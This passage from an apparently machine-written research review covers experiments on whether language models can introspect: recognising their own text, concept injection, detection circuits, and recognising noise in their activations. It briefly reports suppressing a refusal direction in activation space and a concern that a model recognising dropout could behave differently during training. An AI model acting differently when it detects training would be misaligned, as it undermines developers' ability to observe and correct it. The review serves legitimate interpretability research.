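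Training did not reward these predictions, and because the labels were random, the model could not have used common sense to make them. But it was trained to link each question to its label, and the test restricted its output to the same 50 labels, so a model that simply produced the label associated with the question would predict correctly. The researchers also explain the result as a learned association. To show that the model treats the question as one about itself, they would need to ask the model what a different model's first word would be and get a different answer.

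### Recognising its own text

A language model's ability to recognise its own text comes closer to self-tracking that develops without a training benefit. During pre-training, the model predicts text that it cannot influence, so distinguishing its own writing from anyone else's doesn't improve its predictions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a difference between self-written and other text in how confidently models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They measured this by the prediction's entropy, which is zero when the model is certain and rises as more continuations become plausible. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 in their units. Entropy here measures confidence in a single prediction, not the simplicity of the network's function.

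Five post-trained models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference persisted when all five adopted the same persona, such as a pirate. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which has had only pre-training, showed no such difference. Among post-trained models, the effect was almost absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

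In checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3 32B, the effect first appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, but only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation. Training on preferred and rejected answers extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it further. The first two stages don't train the model on text it is currently producing, so they don't obviously train it to recognise its own output. Reinforcement learning could, because it rewards the results of the model's own responses.

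G. and Lindsey suggest that recognition may start as a side effect of confidence. Even base models become less certain after a surprising token and more certain after an expected one. Post-training makes a model more confident in the assistant's role, so its own replies contain few surprising tokens, which makes it more confident still. In support, they found that changing the model's internal representation of surprise could raise or lower its uncertainty. This mechanism compares incoming text with the model's last prediction, so it uses the model's own state, but it doesn't need to represent the model as an author.

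Llama-3.1-70B could also state whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When the opening had been inserted, the model put the probability of insertion between 0.56 and 0.99 across five test topics. When the researchers altered what the model had stored about the user's question to match the inserted topic, this probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. Changing the representation of surprise had no effect on these answers. G. and Lindsey conclude that explicit detection compares the text with a stored intention and works separately from the drop in uncertainty.

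### Simplicity or existing language skills

Atkinson and colleagues note that the late rise in faithfulness in Qwen3-32B resembles grokking. In one case of grokking, complexity fell after the network had begun to generalise. Similarly, Qwen3-32B could first learn its choices through many scattered adjustments, then replace them with one compact representation of each preference, which its reports can also use. The overlap between the parts of the model used for choices and reports is consistent with this. But grokking improves performance on the trained task, whereas the late improvement here was in self-report, which training never included. The researchers did not measure whether the model became simpler between the two checkpoints.

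Some of their other results are hard to reconcile with a simplicity account. Only the choices counted towards the loss, so using the same representation for choices and reports did not make the trained task any simpler to solve. A simplicity bias might favour a compact record of each preference, but it gives no reason to store that record where the model can put it into words. Qwen3-14B could report its preferences much more faithfully when only its early layers were trained, yet training all layers did not produce that solution. Either the early-layer solution is not simpler, or training does not reliably find the simpler one. The early-layer solution may also be less accurate on the choices, since restricting the layers could slow learning of them.

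The reuse of existing skills explains more of the evidence. A language model learns from human text how preferences relate to descriptions of them, so fine-tuning only has to store a new preference where the model can apply those skills to it. In one run, when Qwen3-32B could reason in writing before answering, its reports stayed comparatively faithful throughout training. The information was apparently available before the model could report it directly. After the large model reached its faithful checkpoint, 24 training steps were enough to give it a new preference that it could report.

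If self-description relies on general language skills, it should be less accurate for traits that no one has deliberately trained into a model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.04. The models' answers about capable AI agents in general predicted their own behaviour somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.16.

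Reuse and simplicity could still be compatible if simplicity is measured by how little fine-tuning changes a pre-trained model. The simplest way to learn a preference may then be to adjust a concept the model already has, which would also produce an accurate self-description with almost no further change. The rank-1 adapters show that such small changes are possible. But this argument depends on what the model learned from human text, so it gives no reason to expect a self-model in a network without that training.

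Researchers could test the simplicity account by estimating the adapter's complexity at closely spaced checkpoints during the period when decision performance is almost constant. If the account is right, complexity should fall as faithfulness rises, and stronger weight decay should make both changes happen earlier. If faithfulness rises without a fall in complexity, the move to earlier layers would need a different explanation.

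## Whether self-reports draw on internal states

A language model can describe itself correctly without drawing on its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to. A model may also work out the answer from the prompt, or repeat what people write about themselves, as the imitation objection holds. Even when a model learns preferences from choices alone and reports them accurately, it could be using stored knowledge of those preferences rather than observing its choice as it happens.

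### Privileged access and second-order representation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for calling a report introspective. The first is privileged access, which requires the report to depend on information from internal states that the input alone doesn't provide. If an outsider who saw only the prompt could predict the correct report equally well, the model's success would not show that it has access to its own states. A stricter version, which Singh and colleagues take from earlier work, requires the self-report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

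The second condition is second-order computation. A first-order representation is about the task, for example that a film review is positive, while a second-order representation is about another representation, for example that the model's answer was a guess. Everything a network outputs depends on its hidden states (the activations of its inner layers), so this dependence is not enough to make an output introspective. A model that classifies reviews uses its own representation of sentiment, but nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever their overall size exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect alterations reliably without representing anything about the system's states.

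Lindsey uses four criteria to judge a self-report. The report must be accurate, it must be grounded in the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own earlier output. The fourth criterion, that the model must have a metacognitive representation of the state, is close to Singh and colleagues' second condition. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the units that make a model produce the word "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" because that word is now the most likely. The answer is accurate and depends on the stimulated state, but the model did not represent being in that state before it produced the word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence on the fourth criterion.

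### Predicting oneself better than an observer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access to itself. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on data about the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it has information about itself that its behaviour does not reveal.

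Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reply that the two models differ in more than their access. If they learned from different data or have different inductive biases, one may predict the first model's answers better simply because it resembles the first model. For example, an exact copy of the first model could predict its answers well by answering each question itself.

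Song and colleagues tested for privileged access without fine-tuning. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, and these probabilities show which sentences it treats as normal. The experiment compared them with the model's answers to direct questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of similar models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they did not, and describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed overall.

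Singh and colleagues argue that even if Binder and colleagues' result shows privileged access, it does not meet their second condition. The model might simulate its answer to the hypothetical question and report the outcome without representing its own states. Binder and colleagues also trained the model to predict its own behaviour, so the experiment cannot show whether such an ability develops without a self-modelling objective.

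### Labels computed from hidden states

Another way to test for privileged access is to ask a model to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, Ji-An and colleagues used short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. They trained a classifier to detect unethical actions from a model's hidden states and split the descriptions into two groups by the classifier's scores. They then gave the model descriptions with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it monitors its activations.

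But the label almost always matches whether the action was wrong, which is already clear from the text. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical judgements before training the classifier. The new labels still came from the model's hidden states but were no longer related to the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

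In a second version, the labels came from the direction in which the hidden states varied most. Simple classifiers matched or exceeded the model's accuracy using only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before any layer has processed it.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt claims. Suppose the prompt asserts that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three levels of internal support its own answer, or the false one, had received. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well:

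| Model | Support for | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Learned answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | False answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Learned answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B | False answer | 42% | 50% |

These controls remove the evidence for privileged access, but they are weaker evidence that models lack it. Shuffling the ethical judgements produces an arbitrary combination of activations that the model probably doesn't use, and a model could lack access to that combination but still have access to more useful states.

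### Concept injection

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the hidden states while the text stays the same. Lindsey did this in four steps.

1. He prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", and recorded the activations **a** just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference, **v** = **a**(bread) − average **a**(other words), is the concept vector.
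2. He added a multiple of this vector to the activations **h** at one layer, so that they became **h** + α**v**, where α is the injection strength. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the reply.
3. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's activations. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
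4. A second language model graded the reply. To count as a success, the reply had to be coherent, claim a detection and name the right concept, with the claim coming before any mention of the concept.

The last requirement prevents the model from inferring the injection from its own repeated mentions of bread. The question also matters because a vector for "bread" makes that word more likely but has no obvious connection with the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought".

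Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Other Claude models succeeded less often. No production model reported an injection in 100 trials without one, but some variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests gave many false alarms. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the detections.

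Success depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey omitted it and only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

In another test, he inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. This agrees with evidence from Llama-3.1-70B that explicit detection of inserted text relies on a stored intention.

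### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports results for a smaller open model, Gemma3-27B. The figures for the two larger models come from the layer with the highest rate on each measure and count only coherent replies.

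| Model | Detected an injection | Detected it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The two largest models had few trials without injections. If Qwen's true false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no false alarms in 30 trials.

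The researchers suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which would hide some detections. They therefore suppressed refusals by removing a direction in activation space that leads the model to decline requests. At strength 4, the unmodified Gemma model also did better, detecting about 39 per cent of injections.

All three models detected injections much more often than they identified the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses were typically common, concrete and pleasant words with no connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, the model names the right concept only because the vector makes that word more likely.

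Two further experiments with Qwen support this view. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the model detected it almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the middle and later layers. Wrong guesses also came earlier in the reply, after about 12 words, while correct ones took 43 words on average for injections at layer 35.

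Lederman and Mahowald also asked control questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had received an injected thought as to claim that it had received one itself. At layer 30 and a high injection strength, it also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials. In the layers selected for closer study, the detection rate was still higher than the rates of these false claims, so a bias towards "yes" does not fully explain it.

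### Unusual states and altered states

Lindsey's trials had either an injection or nothing unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt describes the model as obsessed with a concept and wanting to relate everything to it. This makes the model's state unusual without anyone directly altering its activations.

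Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, as Claude had. But they also often reported an injection in the gaslight condition. When Singh and colleagues let them choose between a textual manipulation, an altered activation and no intervention, neither model could tell the two manipulations apart. Llama mostly chose the altered activation, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

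Singh and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to irregularity would explain the results equally well, but not that models cannot introspect. A system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them, so a model that fails to distinguish the two manipulations may still have second-order representations.

They could not test the Claude models. Lindsey has some evidence that those models make a finer distinction, between an injected concept and the text they are reading. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name a word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the models performed both tasks well above chance, so they did not simply mistake the concept for part of the text.

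Models that process images seem to confuse what they think with what they see more easily. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that such a model often described an injected concept as visible in the picture. The researchers then replaced the picture's internal representation with that of a plain grey image. When the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier, the model again reported the concept as a thought. Starting at a later layer did not help, so the real image had already interfered with the report.

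### How Gemma detects an injection

The objection about irregularity would be weaker if researchers could show how a model produces its report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces this process in Gemma3-27B, using a tool that breaks each layer's computation into features, components that respond to particular patterns.

By default, "gate" features in the later layers push the model towards answering "no". An injection activates other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it. Different concepts activate different carriers. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to "granite". The carriers suppress the gates, which makes it easier for the model to answer "yes".

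To test this account, the researchers reset the main gates to their values without an injection, and the share of injections the model detected fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gate values from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of them. Suppressing the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. The features that most strongly promote "yes" had no meaningful effect on detection.

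Resetting the gates had much less effect on whether the model could name the concept. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept in 57.7 per cent of trials before the reset and 46.2 per cent after. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting an injection and identifying it.

The circuit also does more than respond to vectors that happen to point towards "yes". For 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between their vectors and the opposite of that difference both triggered a detection. They could not both have done so if detection depended only on pointing towards "yes".

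*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found gates, along with "router" components that influence which position in the text the model reports as altered. It interprets these as a functional form of metacognition because, before answering, the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it. This is the kind of evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for, but it does not settle whether their second condition is met. Carriers and gates could be a more elaborate version of the threshold rule, responding to disturbances without representing them as changes to the model's own states.

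### The stage of training at which detection appears

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares the published training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B. Neither the base model nor the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one, and both gave many false alarms. The model first distinguished them after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

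The researchers also trained the models themselves on 5,000 preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of injections detected minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points, so a model that cannot tell whether an injection occurred scores zero or below.

| Training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Published model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
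| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| DPO on the base model, without fine-tuning first | +8.4 |

The preferred answers alone did not produce the ability, so the contrast between better and worse answers matters. The subject area makes little difference, since removing any one area from the preference data did not eliminate the ability, and training on any single area produced it to some extent.

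Detection thus appears without a self-modelling objective. But the simplicity argument does not predict this, because people's preference between two answers does not normally depend on the model's activations. The researchers did not measure whether DPO made the network simpler or find out why it has this effect.

They also trained a single vector, added to every computation, to make Gemma report injections correctly. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. The researchers think the vector mostly makes existing abilities easier to express, although here the training rewarded accurate reports of internal states.

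### Recognising noise

Concept vectors carry meaning, so it is hard to tell whether a model is reporting the injection or the vector is simply influencing its reply. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) instead tests eight open models, including the recent Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, with disturbances that carry no meaning. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, while Gaussian noise adds a random number to each activation.

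They first disturbed one of two sentences and asked the models which one had been disturbed. With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right at least about 80 per cent of the time, and most were always right. The models still correctly answered ordinary questions about the two sentences, such as which was about animals, so they were not simply drawn to the disturbed sentence.

In tests that used a single sentence and a yes-or-no question, no model reported a disturbance in more than 12.6 per cent of undisturbed trials. At the highest strengths of dropout and noise, most models detected dropout at least 66 per cent of the time and noise at least 95.9 per cent of the time.

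Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both types as the disturbance grew stronger. They also did so when the choices were "masking" and "jitter", but not with any of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "X" and "Y". Both models learned less well from labelled examples when the researchers swapped the labels. Yet according to their developers' reports, neither model was trained with either disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues consider it a mystery how the models connect an unfamiliar internal state with the right word. They also see a safety concern, because some developers train with dropout, and a model that recognised it could behave differently during training.

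Their results complicate the finding about DPO. The base version of OLMo could locate a disturbance better than chance, and every later version did so with over 95 per cent accuracy. But the base model answered the yes-or-no question at chance. DPO made the model more likely to answer "no" to any question without a clear answer, such as how a coin had landed, but did not reduce its sensitivity to disturbances.

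One possible explanation for both studies' results is that pre-training gives the model information about disturbances, and DPO adds a default answer of "no" that a disturbance can override. The gates in Gemma fit this explanation because they respond much more weakly to injections in the base model. But the studies used different disturbances and questions, so the comparison is indirect.

### Information that a model has but does not report

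Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how easy it is to find the information that such reports need. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations of one. They asked the model which sentence's activations had been changed, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer. Random guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

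| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of pre-training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe could easily extract the information long before the model could report it. Before any training, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time. In three other networks with random weights, a probe could still identify the sentence more often than chance after 256 further tokens of text, with no question in the prompt.

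An untrained network has learned nothing about itself, so the trace of a disturbance is not a self-model. It exists because each layer passes its activations on to the next. Training adds the ability to turn this trace into an answer. Rubin and colleagues argue that a model could learn to do this without any general ability to inspect its own computation. However, the probe does not show that the model uses the same trace. The results in the table also come from a very strong injection at the first layer. With an equally strong injection at layer 6, the released model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.1 per cent for the probe.

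A model may also fail to report a state that affects what it does. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected a representation of pain into a model. The injection changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could still detect the representation where the model formed its answer. The researchers could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, none of their methods produced more reports of pain than the matched controls did, even when they asked while the state was present. The one exception was an excess of 2.2 percentage points.
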